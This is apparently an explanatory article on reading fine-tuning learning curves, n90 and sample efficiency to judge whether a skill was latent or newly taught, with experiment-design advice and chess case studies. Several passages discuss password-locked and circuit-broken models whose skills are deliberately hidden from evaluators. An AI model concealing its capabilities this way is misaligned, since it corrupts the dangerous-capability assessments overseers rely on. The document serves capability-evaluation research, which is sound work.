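# Learning-curve shape and sample efficiency as evidence that fine-tuning unlocks a skill

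## The claim, its terms and the reasoning behind it

Fine-tuning is extra training that a language model receives after pretraining, the long first phase in which it learns to predict text from a very large general collection. Fine-tuning uses far less data, and the data here are demonstrations, examples that each pair a task with a good answer. A model often does much better on a test after fine-tuning. The training may have brought out a skill the model already had, which researchers call elicitation, or taught it a skill it lacked. A latent skill is one that the model has but does not show under the prompts people have tried so far.

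As a rule of thumb, evaluators often use the learning curve to judge whether fine-tuning elicited a skill the model already had or taught it a new one. The curve plots the model's score on held-out questions against the number of distinct training examples, with a fresh copy of the same model fine-tuned on, say, 4, 16, 64 and 256 demonstrations. (Many papers also use "learning curve" for the loss within a single training run, plotted against training steps.) If the score jumps and then levels off after some tens of examples, the evaluator concludes that the skill was latent. If it gains about the same number of points each time the data doubles, the evaluator concludes that the training taught the skill.

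A saturating curve rises fast and then levels off. A log-linear curve gains a constant number of points each time the number of examples doubles, so it is a straight line on a logarithmic horizontal axis. Comparing curves requires a common scale based on the ceiling, which is the best performance the model reaches by any means tried or, when someone hid the skill on purpose, the performance the model is known to have. The gap closed is the gain so far divided by the distance from the starting score to the ceiling. A model that starts at 20%, has a ceiling of 70% and reaches 60% with 64 examples has closed 40 of the 50 points, or 80% of the gap. The n90 is the number of examples at which the model closes 90% of the gap. A low n90 means high sample efficiency, since the model needs few examples to reach a given level. Part of any gain may come from format learning, in which the model learns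 how to lay out or choose an answer (giving one letter instead of a paragraph, for example) without getting better at finding it.

The difference between elicitation and teaching matters most when the skill is dangerous. Donoway, Joren and colleagues (2026) point out in *Excess Description Length of Learning Generalizable Predictors* that a latent skill and an absent one can start from the same score. Two models might both fail to write working attack code, for example, even though one has the latent skill. Someone with few examples and little computing power may be able to bring that skill out. If the skill is absent, that person has to supply the missing knowledge, which is a higher and more predictable barrier. An evaluator who finds a latent skill therefore has reason to treat the model as though it had passed the test, especially if outsiders will be able to fine-tune it. Developers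 base decisions about training and deployment on such measurements, and Greenblatt, Roger and colleagues (2024) warn in *Stress-Testing Capability Elicitation With Password-Locked Models* that failing to elicit a model's capabilities could lead to catastrophic failures.

### What it means to have a skill

Greenblatt and colleagues informally define what it means for a model to exhibit a skill and to possess one. A model exhibits a skill if it produces high-quality responses across inputs that represent the task. It possesses the skill if it exhibits it under some "reasonable" prompt, meaning one that does not itself supply the skill. In their example of translating single words from French to English, a prompt that asks the model to imitate a professional translator is reasonable, but one that includes a French–English dictionary is not, because the dictionary supplies the translations.

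Nobody can use this definition to prove that a model lacks a skill, because a prompt that no one has thought of might still work. As Greenblatt and colleagues acknowledge, it also leaves out skills that no prompt reaches but light fine-tuning would easily bring out, which anyone who holds the model's weights could exploit. This is a problem for a test that works by fine-tuning, and the dictionary example suggests a way to fix it. Ten French words with their translations cannot contain the French vocabulary, so a model that translates a thousand other words well after training on those ten must have had the vocabulary already. After training on twenty thousand pairs, it could have learned the vocabulary from them. The learning-curve test therefore limits the size of the training set, much as the definition limits prompts to "reasonable" ones.

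*The Master Key Hypothesis* (2026) defines these terms differently. It counts a capability as present when average performance stays significantly above a baseline, even after small rewordings of the question and the prompt. A capability is latent if prompting or steering (adjusting the model's internal activations as it runs) can bring it out, and absent if the model needs explicit training to acquire it. Under these definitions, it is unclear whether a skill that appears only after five training examples is latent or absent.

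Li and Liu (2026), in *On Distinguishing Capability Elicitation from Capability Creation in Post-Training*, define a model's capabilities by what it can produce within a finite budget of sampling, search and training, a set they call its accessible support. The budget matters because a language model gives almost every string of text some probability above zero, so asking whether it could ever produce a given output is too weak a test. Some behaviours appear in ordinary use. Others are so rare that a single attempt misses them, though a hundred attempts would include one. Still others require a series of unlikely steps that ordinary sampling does not complete. Li and Liu count training that makes a rare behaviour common as elicitation, even when it produces a large jump on a benchmark. They therefore hold that the size of a gain does not settle whether training elicited a capability or created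 one, and that the answer can change with the budget.

### Choosing a behaviour and learning new items

The rule of thumb is plausible because choosing among skills a model already has takes less information than acquiring a new one. A pretrained model can continue most prompts in several ways. Donoway and colleagues give the example "What is 2 + 2?", to which "4", "A simple addition problem" and "2 × 2" are all correct replies in some sense. One demonstration shows which kind of reply the task calls for. *Beyond Prediction* (2026) describes a line of work that treats demonstrations as evidence about an underlying task.

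Suppose the model already has 1,024 candidate behaviours and the test rewards one of them. Singling it out takes 10 bits of information, since 1,024 is 2 to the power of 10. If each example rules out half of the remaining behaviours, 512 remain after one example, 32 after five and one after ten. Real examples may not halve the set so exactly. If each wrong behaviour has an even chance of matching any given example by luck, ten examples still leave one rival on average, and fourteen leave none in about 94% of cases. The number of examples needed grows only with the logarithm of the number of candidates, so a model with a million candidates needs about twenty.

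Richer answers further reduce the number of examples needed. An answer that takes one of four equally likely values can rule out three quarters of the candidate rules, so five examples would be enough. Donoway and colleagues describe the extreme case, where only one rule is consistent with the first example and no uncertainty remains. Greenblatt and colleagues found something close to this in password-locked models, which developers train to show a skill only when the prompt contains a password. On tasks that call for a long written answer, fine-tuning on one demonstration often recovered most of the hidden performance.

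A similar contrast appears in in-context learning, where the demonstrations are in the prompt and the model's weights do not change. Pan, Gao and colleagues (2023), in *What In-Context Learning "Learns" In-Context*, tested three families of models on 16 classification datasets. In one condition they gave the demonstrations random labels, so the model could recognise the task but could not learn from the pairing of inputs and labels. Even the smallest GPT-3 model beat chance by about 10 points with eight examples, but accuracy stayed largely flat as they added demonstrations. In another condition they replaced the labels with arbitrary numbers, letters or symbols, which forced the model to learn a new mapping. Large models kept improving with more of these demonstrations.

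*Label Words as Local Task Vectors in In-Context Learning* (2024) reports a similar pattern for a task that draws on stored knowledge, where one demonstration raised accuracy from 0 to 70% and later ones added little. A categorisation task needed more than seven demonstrations to pass 80%. These results support the rule's premise, but a prompt holds few examples, and its effects may not carry over to fine-tuning.

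Now suppose that a skill consists of 200 separate items that the model lacks, such as the meanings of 200 words. Each training example contains one item drawn at random, all items are equally common, one example is enough to learn an item, and no item helps with any other. The chance that a given item has not appeared after n examples is (199/200)^n, so the model is expected to have learned 22% of the items after 50 examples, 63% after 200 and 95% after 600. Learning all of them takes much longer, because late examples mostly repeat old items. When k items are still missing, the next new one takes 200/k examples on average, so the full set takes 200 × (1 + 1/2 + 1/3 + … + 1/200), or about 1,176 examples. The last ten items account for about 586 of those. This is the coupon collector's problem, which Donoway and colleagues use as their model of teaching.

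Choosing among 1,024 behaviours thus takes ten to fifteen examples, while covering 90% of 200 missing items takes about 460. The gap widens with size, because choosing needs only one more example when the number of candidates doubles, whereas learning needs twice as many when the number of missing items doubles.

The curves differ much less in shape. Hutter (2021), in *Learning Curve Theory*, analyses a simple learner that memorises each item it sees and fails on all others. He shows that with m equally common items, its error after n examples is roughly e^(−n/m). This curve saturates, and m sets only its scale, so with n on a logarithmic axis, changing m shifts the curve sideways without changing its shape. With five missing items instead of 200, the learner covers 90% of them after ten or eleven examples, and an evaluator applying the rule of thumb would call the skill latent.

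The same curve can also look log-linear in the middle of its rise. For 200 items, coverage at 50, 100, 200 and 400 examples is 22%, 39%, 63% and 87%. An evaluator who tried only those four sizes would see gains of 17, 24 and 23 points per doubling and no sign of a plateau.

### Where log-linear curves come from

A curve that stays log-linear over a long range needs an additional condition, which a heavy tail in the frequency of the items can provide. Under Zipf's law, which describes word counts well, the second most common item is half as frequent as the most common, the third is a third as frequent, and so on.

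Let there be M items, with item i making up a share c/i of the data. The shares have to add up to 1, so c = 1/(1 + 1/2 + … + 1/M), which is close to 1/(ln M + 0.58). After n draws, item i has come up nc/i times on average. As a rough cut, count an item as learned once that average reaches 1, which holds for every item up to rank cn. If the test questions follow the same frequencies, the score is the combined share of the learned items:

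score(n) ≈ c × (1 + 1/2 + … + 1/(cn)) ≈ c × (ln(cn) + 0.58)

Since n appears only inside the logarithm, doubling the data adds c × ln 2 to the score whatever n was. Each doubling also doubles the number of learned items, but the new ones are proportionally rarer, so the gain stays constant. With M = 10,000, c is about 0.102 and each doubling adds about 7 points. The line stays nearly straight from some tens of examples into the tens of thousands, where unlearned items begin to run out.

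Hutter treats the general case, in which frequency falls with rank as i^−(α+1) for some positive α. The error then shrinks as n^−β, with β = α/(1 + α). *Predictable Confabulations* (2026) estimates the exponent α + 1 at 1.23 for the 65,026 concepts in the hierarchy of OpenAlex, a catalogue of scholarly work. That makes β about 0.19, so each doubling of the data would remove about 12% of the remaining error. Over the six or seven doublings that an evaluator can usually run, this curve is hard to distinguish from a straight line. The paper also reports exponents near 1.0 for broad fields and around 3 to 4 for niche topics. At an exponent of 3, each doubling removes 37% of the remaining error and the curve flattens much sooner. However, the shape of the curve depends on the frequencies in the fine-tuning set and the test. Sampling topics evenly flattens the tail, so an evaluator who does this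 should expect a curve closer to the one for equal items.

Learning an item usually takes more than one example, but this mostly shifts the curve along the data axis. In *The Quantization Model of Neural Scaling*, Michaud, Liu and colleagues (2023) assume that a network must meet each discrete skill some threshold number of times before learning it, and they arrive at Hutter's exponent. They then trained small networks on 500 puzzles whose frequencies followed a power law. Performance on each puzzle changed abruptly at some amount of data, while the average improved smoothly. In real language models, however, the loss on most individual words improved at several scales instead of dropping once.

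Log-linear curves are also common in ordinary fine-tuning. *No Second Run* (2026), a report by SII and Xinxu AI on training a 30-billion-parameter model, finds that for most models the score after fine-tuning grows roughly in line with the logarithm of the data. Its authors fit

s(N) = b + k × log10(N/N₀)

where N₀ is the amount of data at the first checkpoint, b is the score there and k is the gain per tenfold increase. They measured the points along one training run, not with a separate fine-tune for each size, so the fit mixes the effect of more data with that of more training steps. They also use k to compare how well different base models learn, which is a reminder that a steady slope is normal even for a model that begins with a good deal of the skill.

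*No "Zero-Shot" Without Exponential Data* (2024), a study of models that handle images and text, found in all 16 comparisons a log-linear relation between performance on a concept and how often the concept appeared in the pretraining data. If a skill consists of separate items and language models follow the same pattern, the items that fine-tuning still has to teach are mostly those that were rare in the pretraining data.

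### How far the amount of data and the shape agree

This table gives the expected share of the gap closed in four idealised cases. For the choosing case, that share is the chance of picking the right behaviour when each wrong behaviour matches an example by luck half the time.

| Training examples | Choosing among 1,024 behaviours | Learning 5 equally common items | Learning 200 equally common items | Learning 10,000 items with Zipf frequencies |
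|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 3% | 67% | 2% | 7% |
| 10 | 63% | 89% | 5% | 13% |
| 25 | 100% | 100% | 12% | 22% |
| 50 | 100% | 100% | 22% | 29% |
| 100 | 100% | 100% | 39% | 36% |
| 200 | 100% | 100% | 63% | 43% |
| 400 | 100% | 100% | 87% | 50% |
| 800 | 100% | 100% | 98% | 57% |
| 1,600 | 100% | 100% | 100% | 64% |

Three of the four curves saturate, but only the first of the four columns describes elicitation. Choosing and learning 200 items differ in where along the axis the curve rises. The theory therefore predicts the amount of data better than it predicts the curve's shape, and even the amount needs a standard of comparison. An n90 of 40 is small for a skill made of hundreds of facts but unremarkable for one made of twenty. Evaluators therefore compare the curve in question with those of reference models known to have or lack the skill.

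Some researchers have drawn the inference from the amount of fine-tuning alone. Vergara-Browne, Patil and colleagues (2026), in *Operationalising the Superficial Alignment Hypothesis via Task Complexity*, describe a dispute over the claim that models learn almost all of their knowledge in pretraining and that later training only brings it out. Critics of the claim reasoned that if a model already had the knowledge for a task, its score should saturate very easily. The critics showed that saturation takes a great deal of fine-tuning on many tasks, and concluded that the claim was incomplete. Vergara-Browne and colleagues reply that terms such as "knowledge" and "capabilities" were never precise enough to support this test. The critics also have to assume that bringing out a skill always takes little fine-tuning.

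A small n90 can also mislead, because some new rules are short enough to learn from a few examples. *Dual Operating Modes of In-Context Learning* (2024) gives a model problems written a(?)b, where the hidden rule is a + b + 1. With a few examples the model falls back on the familiar a + b, but by eight examples it has learned the altered rule. Pan and colleagues found that two of their largest models needed only 16 examples of an arbitrary label mapping to match their accuracy with natural labels. Both results come from prompting, but the same calculation applies to fine-tuning. If each example rules out half the remaining candidate rules, a model needs about 15 examples to identify a rule that takes 15 bits to state, whether or not it has used that rule before.

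One objection is that the model learned nothing new in these cases, since it already had addition and the number 1 and only had to combine them. Pan and colleagues allow for this reading of their own results, noting that what looks like learning a mapping may be an advanced form of recognising one. Counting every short combination of known parts as something the model already "has" would make elicitation cover far more than most evaluators intend, but counting none of them would mean that adding one constant makes a skill new. The working definition does not settle the matter, because a prompt that states the rule in one line could be said either to supply the skill or only to point to it.

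Teaching can also produce a sudden jump. Suppose the 200 items are parts of one skill that works only when all of them are in place. The chance that a random training set contains all 200 is about 3% at 800 examples and about 94% at 1,600, so the score would jump when the training set doubles from 800 to 1,600. Donoway and colleagues describe a related effect in which the information gained per example rises as the data approaches full coverage. They measure it with excess description length, the bits of generalizable information that a model takes from its training data. For layered data, built from rules within rules, *Learning curves theory for hierarchically compositional data with power-law distributed features* (2025) derives an S-shaped curve, with little progress at first and a steep rise later, and experiments with deep networks confirm it.

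Eliciting a skill the model already has can be slow if the model gives the behaviour a very low probability. Selecting a behaviour with a probability of one in a thousand takes about 10 bits of information, and one in a million takes about 20. Similarly, in Li and Liu's account, the push that training must give a behaviour grows with the log of the ratio between its probability in the demonstrations and its probability in the original model, and it grows without limit as the latter approaches zero. In theory, then, a skill that is a thousand times less probable needs only about ten more examples, if each example halves the remaining possibilities.

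In practice, training takes far more examples than the five-example calculation for four-way answers might suggest. Greenblatt and colleagues needed a few hundred to recover most of the hidden performance on MMLU, a multiple-choice exam across many subjects. They suggest that a multiple-choice answer gives the model less information than a full written response and is easier to memorise. In *The Elicitation Game*, Hofstätter, Van Der Weij and colleagues (2025) built models using circuit-breaking, which disrupts the internal activity behind a skill and so makes the skill harder to recover than a password lock alone does.

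## Planning the training runs

Greenblatt and colleagues needed a few hundred examples on MMLU, a number that depended on their training recipe as well as their model. With too few passes over the data or a badly chosen learning rate, the same model would have needed more examples, and its learning curve would have looked more like that of a model learning a new skill. Evaluators who want to interpret a curve's shape have to make sure the recipe isn't what produced it, and most of this work comes before the first run.

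### Sizes, draws and test questions

The training-set sizes should be evenly spaced on a logarithmic axis, because the rule of thumb is about the gain per doubling. Quadrupling the size from 1 to 4,096 gives seven sizes, and the model without fine-tuning gives the point at zero. Doubling gives thirteen sizes. The coarser grid locates n90 only to within a factor of four, so it makes sense to run it first and then add sizes around the bend. The range matters more than the spacing. It should start at 1 because a single demonstration can bring out most of a skill on tasks with long answers. It should reach the thousands because a curve that is about to flatten can look straight for several doublings.

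The training sets should be nested, so that the 16-example set contains the 4-example set, for instance. To build them, the evaluator shuffles the pool of examples once and takes the first n for each size. Any difference between two sizes then comes from the added examples and training noise. However, an odd example near the front of the list affects every size, so the evaluator should reshuffle several times and build new nested sets from each ordering.

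Small training sets need the most orderings. On a balanced yes/no task, four random examples all carry the same label one time in eight, and a model fine-tuned on such a set may learn to give that answer every time. On a four-option exam, four random examples cover all four letters in only 9% of draws. *Entailment as Few-Shot Learner* (2021) reports that results on small datasets can change dramatically with a new split, and it averages over five random training sets of eight examples per class. Ten orderings for sizes up to 64 and three for larger sizes would be reasonable. At the largest sizes, close agreement between draws can be misleading because the sets overlap. If the pool holds 5,000 examples, two random sets of 4,096 share about 82% of their members.

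Random choices during training change the score even when the data is identical. *Task Format as a Factor in Adaptation* (2026) compares two ways of fine-tuning a prompt-safety classifier, with 15 random seeds for each, and finds a difference of 2.1 points with a 90% confidence interval from 1.2 to 3.0. With only three runs per training-set size, a 2-point gain between neighbouring sizes is therefore weak evidence that the extra data helped.

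All runs should be tested on the same questions. With 500 questions and a score near 50%, the standard error from sampling is about 2.2 points, and 2,000 questions would halve it. None of the test questions should have a near-duplicate in the training pool, because duplicates distort the shape of the curve as well as its height. Suppose 5% of the test questions each have a near-copy in a pool of 4,096 examples. A 64-example training set has a 1.6% chance of containing any given copy, whereas the full pool contains them all. Copying could then add up to 5 points at the right-hand end of the curve and almost nothing at the left, which would look as if fine-tuning were teaching the skill steadily, with gains arriving late. Hyperparameter tuning needs a third set of questions, separate from both training and test.

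### The starting score and the ceiling

The starting score should be the best one that prompting can reach. *Chess as a case study in hidden capabilities in ChatGPT* first put ChatGPT's strength at around 1,000 Elo (the chess rating scale). According to a later correction, gpt-3.5-turbo-instruct, a related model that continues text instead of holding a conversation, plays at about 1,800 to 2,000 with the right prompt. An evaluator who started from a poor prompt would credit fine-tuning with gains that a better prompt could have produced.

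Suppose a model scores 20% with a plain prompt and 45% with the best of twenty prompts, its ceiling is 70%, and fine-tuning on 16 examples brings it to 55%. The fine-tune closed 70% of the gap measured from the plain prompt, but 40% measured from the best prompt. Both figures are worth reporting, since the first includes any gain from learning which task the prompt posed. The prompt search should include prompts with worked examples. Sun and Dredze (2024), in *Amuro & Char*, compared prompts with zero, two, four and six examples and used four, noting that models with only pretraining tend to do poorly with no examples. Examples in the prompt also count as data, so the fair comparison for a four-example prompt is a four-example fine-tune.

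The ceiling is harder to determine, because nobody knows it unless someone hid the skill on purpose. If the evaluator uses the largest run's score as the ceiling, every curve ends at 100% of the gap, even one that is still climbing. Suppose a model starts at 20% and scores 40%, 50% and 60% with 256, 1,024 and 4,096 examples. With a ceiling of 60%, its n90 is roughly 2,400 examples. If the model could reach 90%, the largest run closed only 57% of the gap and n90 lies beyond the grid. The evaluator should extend the grid until the scores at two successive sizes agree within the noise. Because a curve can still flatten below the ceiling when the model cannot imitate the demonstrations well, the evaluator should also try other ways to reach a high score, such as reinforcement learning.

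### More data also means more updates

Each training update adjusts the model's weights once, after the model processes a small batch of examples. Many fine-tuning recipes fix the number of epochs, or full passes through the training set, so a larger set also brings more updates. With batches of eight and three epochs, 16 examples produce 6 updates and 4,096 produce 1,536. Six small updates may be too few to bring out a skill the model already has. The score would then rise with each increase in training-set size because of the added updates. It would look as if fine-tuning had taught the skill, even if a few examples could have brought it out with more updates.

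Researchers ran into this problem with BERT, an earlier language model that they fine-tuned mostly for classification. *Revisiting Few-sample BERT Fine-tuning* (2020) notes that the usual three epochs on 1,000 examples amount to only 96 updates. In its experiments with 200 to 3,200 updates, longer training improved both stability and performance, though the best length varied by task.

Mosbach, Andriushchenko and Klakow (2020), in *On the Stability of Fine-tuning BERT*, separated the effect of having less data from the effect of making fewer updates. They cut three datasets to 1,000 examples each and trained with 25 random seeds, first for three epochs and then for as many updates as the full dataset would have received. With three epochs, many more runs failed than with the full data, meaning they did no better than a classifier that always picks the most common label. With the full number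 of updates, only one run failed across the three datasets, and the spread between seeds was nearly as small as with the full data. Average scores on all three were still lower than with the full data. The failures therefore came from too few updates, while part of the loss in score came from having less data, so a learning curve with a fixed number of epochs mixes the two effects.

One alternative is to fix the number of updates. The table compares this with fixing the number of epochs and with the rule Greenblatt and colleagues used, which was to try three training lengths for each task and size and keep the best.

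| Training examples | Updates with 3 epochs, batches of 8 | Epochs if every run processes 4,096 examples, counting repeats | Epochs tried under Greenblatt and colleagues' rule |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 3 | 4,096 | 256, 512, 1,024 |
| 4 | 3 | 1,024 | 64, 128, 256 |
| 16 | 6 | 256 | 16, 32, 64 |
| 64 | 24 | 64 | 4, 8, 16 |
| 256 | 96 | 16 | 1, 2, 4 |
| 1,024 | 384 | 4 | 1, 2, 4 |
| 4,096 | 1,536 | 1 | 1, 2, 4 |

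Using the same number of updates at every training set size removes one confound but adds another, because enough updates for one pass over 4,096 examples would make the model process a single example 4,096 times. Tuning the training length at each size avoids having to fix either the number of updates or the number of epochs. *Adaptive Fine-Tuning of Transformer-Based Language Models for Named Entity Recognition* (2022) finds that the right number of epochs depends heavily on the size of the training set.

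Greenblatt and colleagues report that many epochs worked best on small sets, while more recent advice is to stop after about two. In *Post-Training Science for Supervised Fine-Tuning*, O'Neill, Jayasekara and Partridge (2026) trained on 5,000 examples for one, two, four and eight epochs, and held-out loss was lowest at about two. These findings may be compatible because the small-set runs do less training in total. Training for 64 epochs on 16 examples processes only 1,024 examples, counting repeats, while two epochs on 5,000 process 10,000.

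Their experiments also show that new examples help more than repeating old ones. Training on 10,000 examples gave a lower held-out loss than training on 5,000 for twice as many epochs in all 12 comparisons, by 16% on average. From two epochs to eight, held-out loss rose by 40–120% on the harder tasks, while task scores held steady or improved. An evaluator who wants to measure the most a model can do should therefore choose the training length by task score rather than held-out loss.

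The training length should be chosen on questions outside the test set. Greenblatt and colleagues chose the length with the best average test score over three seeds, which favours lucky results. If three lengths were equally good and each average had an independent error of 2 points, the best of them would overstate the true score by about 1.7 points. That matters little for gains of tens of points, but it can distort a comparison between neighbouring training-set sizes. Choosing on validation questions removes this bias, although a four-example run then gets some help from hundreds of extra questions. The help is small, because picking one of nine settings gives the model at most 3.2 bits of information. If each example halves the set of candidate behaviours, that is worth about three examples, so it matters only at the very smallest sizes.

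### Learning rate and low-rank adapters

The learning rate sets how far each update moves the weights. It interacts with the choice between full fine-tuning, which changes every weight, and low-rank adaptation, or LoRA, which leaves the original weights alone and trains a small addition to them. For a weight matrix W, LoRA uses

W′ = W + (α/r) × BA

where A and B are thin matrices that training adjusts, α is a scaling constant, and the rank r sets how many parameters the addition has. LoRA needs much less memory, so it is often the practical choice for a large grid.

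LoRA and full fine-tuning can give nearly the same learning curve. In Thinking Machines' *LoRA Without Regret* (2025), LoRA matched the sample efficiency of full fine-tuning on small and medium datasets, provided it covered all the layers and had a suitable learning rate. O'Neill and colleagues found full fine-tuning at least as good on held-out loss in all 72 matched comparisons, but LoRA kept a median 98% of full fine-tuning's improvement. Lee, Ko and colleagues (2026) found in *Learning Rate Matters* that ordinary LoRA and nine variants peaked within 1–2% of one another once each had a well-tuned learning rate.

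LoRA needs a much higher learning rate than full fine-tuning, though estimates of the ratio differ. Thinking Machines measured a ratio of about 10, O'Neill and colleagues measured about 33, and Thinking Machines' *LoRA Primer* recommends 20 to 100. In *Task Format as a Factor in Adaptation*, a rate four times too high lowered LoRA's score by 3.4 points and full fine-tuning's by only 0.2.

Using a single learning rate for the whole grid can also distort the learning curve. B starts at zero, so the adapter responds slowly at first. For runs of under about 100 updates, Thinking Machines suggests, on anecdotal evidence, a LoRA learning rate nearer 15 times the full fine-tuning rate. A rate tuned at 4,096 examples may therefore be too low for the smallest runs and make a saturating curve look gradual. *Scaling Laws for Transfer* (2021) also notes that with little data, much of the learning happens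 during warm-up, while the rate is still climbing to its full value, so the schedule affects which number of epochs looks best. An evaluator should sweep at least three learning rates at both a small and a large training-set size.

An adapter that is too small can produce the opposite error. In the Thinking Machines experiments, low-rank adapters fell behind once they ran out of capacity, and the slowdown could look like a plateau. But capacity is unlikely to run out at these sizes. At 500 tokens (word pieces) per example and about one bit per token, 4,096 examples hold about 2 million bits. Even a rank-1 adapter for an 8-billion-parameter model has 3 million parameters, which can store about 6 million bits at two bits each. O'Neill and colleagues still found small gains up to a rank of about 64, so that rank is a safe default.

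### Paraphrases and loss within a run

Evaluators who are short of demonstrations often ask a model to rewrite the ones they have. Twenty versions each of 50 problems make 1,000 rows, but still only 50 problems. Plotting that run at 1,000 puts the point more than four doublings too far to the right, which can make a latent skill look as if fine-tuning taught it. Howard and Whitaker (2023), in *Can LLMs learn from a single example?*, suggest that paraphrasing may add little because the model gets effectively the same information each time, but they did not test this conjecture. It is safer to count source problems on the horizontal axis and to keep all versions of a problem on the same side of the split between training and test.

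Howard and Whitaker, writing for the machine-learning group fast.ai, based the conjecture on a strange loss curve. When they fine-tuned a model for three epochs on multiple-choice science questions, the training loss dropped from about 0.8 to 0.5 at the end of the first epoch and from 0.5 to under 0.2 at the end of the second, but barely changed within the second and third epochs. They suspected a bug until other developers reported the same step-shaped curve with different software.

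To find the cause, they ran two epochs without reshuffling the data, raising and then lowering the learning rate within each epoch. In the second epoch, the loss plunged when the model reached the batches it had first processed at a high learning rate. They concluded that the model was memorising questions after a single exposure. In another run, held-out accuracy kept improving in the final epoch even as held-out loss got worse, because the model had become overconfident.

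Liu and Ma (2024), in *The Epochal Sawtooth Phenomenon*, give a different account of a related pattern, in which the loss drops at the start of each epoch and then gradually rises. They trained small BERT-style models and traced the pattern to the way the Adam optimiser scales its updates and to reshuffling, which can put examples from the end of one epoch at the start of the next. The pattern almost vanished without reshuffling and disappeared when they drew each batch at random with replacement. They argue that the pattern need not indicate overfitting. Howard and Whitaker did not reshuffle in their two-epoch test, so memorisation explains that result better.

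On either account, the stairs show how the model does on questions it has already seen. Anyone who mistook such a chart for a learning curve might take the fast drop and flat stretch as evidence that the skill was latent. Within a single run, the first epoch comes closest to a learning curve because every update uses new examples. Thinking Machines found that loss in a single epoch fell linearly with the logarithm of the number of updates. But after 64 examples in such a run, the model has seen each one only once, while a separate fine-tune on the same 64 could have made sixteen passes over them.

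### The chess fine-tunes

Even with careful tuning, a learning curve can level off too low if the training data present the task badly. *When fine-tuning fails to elicit GPT-3.5's chess abilities* (2024) describes a test of this in which gpt-3.5-turbo, the chat version of GPT-3.5, had to choose the next move from a position in a real game. One group of prompts gave all the moves so far in a single block, as a tournament record does. Another group gave them one at a time, as alternating messages between a user and the assistant. Both groups used the same games, and anyone who can read one layout can read the other.

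Before fine-tuning, the rate of illegal moves varied from about 5% to a little over 25% among prompts that nearly always produced something in the form of a move. Fine-tuning removed most of the differences between wordings of the single-block prompt, and the five models trained on that layout often chose the same moves. The models trained on alternating messages made more illegal moves and agreed less with one another. The layouts differed less clearly in the quality of the legal moves. Every fine-tuned model made illegal moves more often than gpt-3.5-turbo-instruct, which made them in about 0.1–0.25% of positions without fine-tuning.

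An evaluator who had tried only alternating messages might have reported a plateau and called the remaining skill absent, when the plateau was a limit of that layout under one training recipe. A claim of absence therefore needs at least two layouts that differ in structure, since different wordings of one layout tend to converge. Good performance in a single layout is enough to show that the model can do the task after that training.

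The result has weaknesses as evidence about fine-tuning in general. Fabien Roger, who worked with Greenblatt on the password-locked models, asked in a comment how many training examples the models received, whether anyone had tuned the learning rate and number of epochs, and whether each setup was run more than once. He added that fine-tuning in the password-lock experiments was severely underpowered with too few epochs or the wrong learning rate. He also asked whether the gap came from exploration. The models trained on moves selected from their own samples, so a worse layout might have produced worse training data. The post does not give a learning curve for either layout, so it does not rule out that the weaker models would have caught up with more data.

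Later work offers explanations for the gap without repeating the fine-tunes. Willison (2024) summarises an analysis by the blogger Dynomight, who attributes most of it to the difference between continuing a text and answering in a chat. With three worked examples and an instruction to repeat all the moves before choosing one, GPT-4o (a later chat model) came close to gpt-3.5-turbo-instruct. This suggests that a better prompt can bring out the skill without any change to the weights. *Rauno's shortform* lists other explanations that Dynomight considered, including that chat training destroys the ability and that the instruct model was trained on more chess games. If chat training had destroyed the ability, the low plateau would partly reflect a real absence of the skill.

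Zhang, Han and colleagues (2025) fine-tuned a model using Forsyth–Edwards Notation, which records where the pieces stand instead of the moves that put them there. The model reached an Elo rating of 1,788. A model can therefore play strong chess after fine-tuning with an unusual notation, but this result does not show whether the fine-tuning elicited an existing skill or taught a new one.

### What one grid costs

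Suppose an evaluator fine-tunes three models at each of the seven sizes: the model in question, a reference model with the skill and one without it. Ten orderings at each of the four smallest sizes and three at each of the others make 49 runs per model, or 147 in all. Trying every combination of three learning rates and three training lengths for each model and size, on one extra ordering, adds 189 runs. The total is 336 runs, or 672 if the evaluator repeats them all with a second layout.

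Greenblatt and colleagues needed about an hour on one H100, a data-centre GPU, for each supervised run on tasks with long answers, using models of around 7 billion parameters. At that rate the grid takes about 670 GPU-hours, or roughly $2,000 at an assumed $3 an hour. Greenblatt and colleagues' whole study used about 4,000 runs and 4,000 GPU-hours, and Sun and Dredze's used about 1,100 GPU-hours.

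Tuning runs are the easiest to cut. If the evaluator sweeps the learning rate only at 16 and 1,024 examples, and tries three training lengths at each of the other five sizes, the tuning runs fall from 189 to 99 per layout. Leaving out the smallest sizes would reduce the computing less than it seems, because most of the computing in Greenblatt and colleagues' experiments went into evaluating the models, and a model fine-tuned on one example takes as long to test as one fine-tuned on thousands.

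## Separating answer format from skill

In the chess fine-tunes, the layout of the task affected the level at which performance settled. The layout of the answer can also produce the jump at the start of a learning curve. Suppose a grading script accepts only replies that end in a single letter. The score after n examples is then

score(n) = u(n) × a(n)

where u(n) is the share of replies in usable form and a(n) is the accuracy among those replies. A model that gives a usable reply to 20% of the questions and gets 60% of those right scores 12%. If 16 demonstrations raise the usable share to 95% and the accuracy stays at 60%, the score rises to 57%. The model has gained 45 points without getting any better at finding answers.

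A model that lacks the skill and guesses among four options would rise from 5% to 24% for the same reason, and its curve would have the same shape. If a stays constant and the evaluator uses the score at the largest size, N, as the ceiling, a cancels out of the gap closed:

gap closed(n) = (u(n)a − u(0)a) / (u(N)a − u(0)a) = (u(n) − u(0)) / (u(N) − u(0))

The n90 of either model then measures only how quickly it learned the format.

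Reporting u and a separately solves much of this problem, provided the evaluator compares accuracy only on questions that the model answered in usable form both before and after training. Before training, a model may give usable replies mainly to easy questions. If it gets 80% of those right, and 60% of a much larger set after training, it may look less skilled only because it now answers harder questions too.

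A reply is also unusable if the model reaches the token limit before finishing it. In *How Output Format Confounds Data Quality and Capability in Instruction Tuning*, Gan, Wei and colleagues (2026) tested models on GSM8K, a set of grade-school maths problems, with limits of 192 and 768 tokens per reply. At the lower limit, fine-tuning seemed to raise a 9-billion-parameter model's accuracy from 1% to 14%. At the higher limit, the original model scored 24% and the fine-tuned version 14.5%. The original needed the extra tokens to finish its reasoning, while the fine-tuned version answered briefly and gained almost nothing from them. An evaluator who used only the lower limit would have reported a 13-point gain, even though fine-tuning reduced accuracy at the higher limit.

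### A toy model of format learning

Donoway and colleagues describe a task in which the model has to learn both the format and the skill. The format takes little information to specify, so the model learns it from a few examples. The skill takes more information and more data. The excess description length (EDL) gained per example therefore spikes early and then falls. It may rise again as the model acquires the skill, or stabilise if there is little left to learn. An accuracy curve would jump and then climb slowly. An evaluator whose largest training set covered only the format-learning phase would see just the jump and a plateau.

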